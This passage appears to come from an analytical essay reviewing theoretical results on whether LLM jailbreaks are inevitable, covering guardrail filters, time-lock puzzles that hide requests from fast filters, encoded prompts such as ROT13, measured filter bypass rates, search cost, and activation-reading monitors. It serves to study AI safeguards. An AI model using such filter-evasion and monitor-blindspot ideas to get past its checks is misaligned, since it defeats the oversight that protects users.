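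The proof applies even to policies that are easy to enforce. Suppose a guardrail blocks every prompt that contains the letter "e". The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the proof applies, and some blocked prompts are incompressible although no checker can prove it. Yet a one-line program enforces the policy perfectly on prompts of any length. The proof also applies to a guardrail that nobody can jailbreak because it blocks every prompt.

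Using Vassilev's theorem to prove that a jailbreak exists would require a definition of harm that doesn't depend on what the policy blocks. It would also require showing that no program can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, that the guardrail lets most harmless prompts through, and that the model gives a harmful answer to at least one prompt the guardrail misses. A guardrail can also block any prompt it cannot show to be safe, although this may mean refusing many harmless requests.

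*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supplies some of these missing pieces for a different problem, in which a guardrail decides whether an agent's program may run on a computer. The paper defines danger by what a program does, not by how it is written. Under that definition, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, because it would have to solve a problem that no program can solve. A finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs, since there are infinitely many. The proof does not rule out a guardrail that blocks everything, or one that blocks every dangerous program along with some safe ones.

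That result is hard to apply to prompts, because a real model accepts prompts of limited length and stops after a limited number of steps. In principle, someone could run the model on every possible prompt, inspect the answers and list the harmful ones. Vassilev offers a separate theorem for prompts of limited length, but its unprovable statement is again about program length. He also points out, correctly, that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test. This is a better reason than the theorem to expect undiscovered jailbreaks, but it concerns the practicality of testing rather than what can be proved.

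### Models that refuse everything

A model that gives the same refusal to every prompt would be safe from jailbreaks. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it because it has no bad component. Su and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the model gives meaningful answers. Ball and colleagues exclude a filter that blocks every prompt by requiring the filter to accept innocent ones. Only Vassilev's theorem still applies when everything is blocked, which is another sign that it is not about jailbreaks.

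These exclusions are reasonable, since nobody wants a model that always refuses. But they mean that the theorems rule out only the combination of perfect safety and some usefulness. The theorems do not show how much usefulness a developer would have to give up for a particular improvement in safety. The proof about refusal-escape directions was limited in the same way, since it ruled out only their perfect removal.

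### The existence of a break and the cost of finding it

A proof that some prompt will defeat a model does not establish whether finding that prompt would take ten minutes or ten trillion years. Encryption is secure even though every encrypted file has a key that opens it, because the key can be too hard to find. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

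The theorem of Wolf and colleagues comes closest to an estimate, because it puts an upper limit on how long the prompt needs to be. But even a short prompt can take a long time to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so an attacker could not find a rare one by trying them all. Wolf and colleagues avoid the search by taking text from a badly behaved copy of the model. This is easy when the weights are public, but an attacker on a closed model would have to use text from another model, which might not work.

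Ball and colleagues construct a model with a hidden mode, for which writing a harmful prompt takes about as much computation as writing an innocent one. They do not show how much work an attacker would need on a model without that mode. In their experiments, two small open filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreaks. These results show that the filters are weak, but the jailbreaks contained no time-lock puzzles, so better training might have stopped many of them.

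Vassilev's proof sets no bound on the effort needed to find an exploit, and he notes that it gives attackers no recipe for one. His practical advice is to keep searching for new jailbreaks, update the guardrails against each one found, and limit the damage from those that succeed. This advice treats security as a matter of degree, with the aim of making a new exploit take more resources to find than attackers have. It is sensible whether or not the theorem establishes what NIST says it does. The minutes or hours that experts needed to break the safeguards on leading models are direct evidence of the effort required, and none of these theorems predicts those times.

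### Training and human judgement

Only some of these results concern training itself. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to any model that still has a bad component after training, whatever the method. It therefore covers refusal training if that training only makes the component rarer, but not a method that removes it. There is a similar difference between suppressing dangerous knowledge in a public model and never teaching it. Dutt and colleagues likewise suggest changing what a model can represent, instead of only making harmful answers less likely.

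The theorem about filters could be an argument for training the main model. It applies to any sufficiently fast filter outside the model, whether the developer trained it or wrote its rules by hand, but it doesn't address what a model can learn to refuse. Ball and colleagues conclude that the system that does the thinking must also do the judging. The model has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the hidden request, and it could then refuse, as o1 did after decoding a request in ROT13. A monitor that reads the model's internal numbers, like the probe in Anthropic's classifiers, has access that the filters in the theorem lack.

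Several of the arguments would also apply to people. A human reviewer could not solve a time-lock puzzle by hand, so the prompts that fool a fast filter would fool the reviewer too. Vassilev says that AI systems are limited in ways similar to humans. The mixture theorem would cover a person only if some part of their character stayed bad whatever anyone said to them, which is as uncertain for people as for models. Banks and hospitals rely on staff whom a clever enough story could deceive, and they manage the risk by limiting what one employee can do alone.
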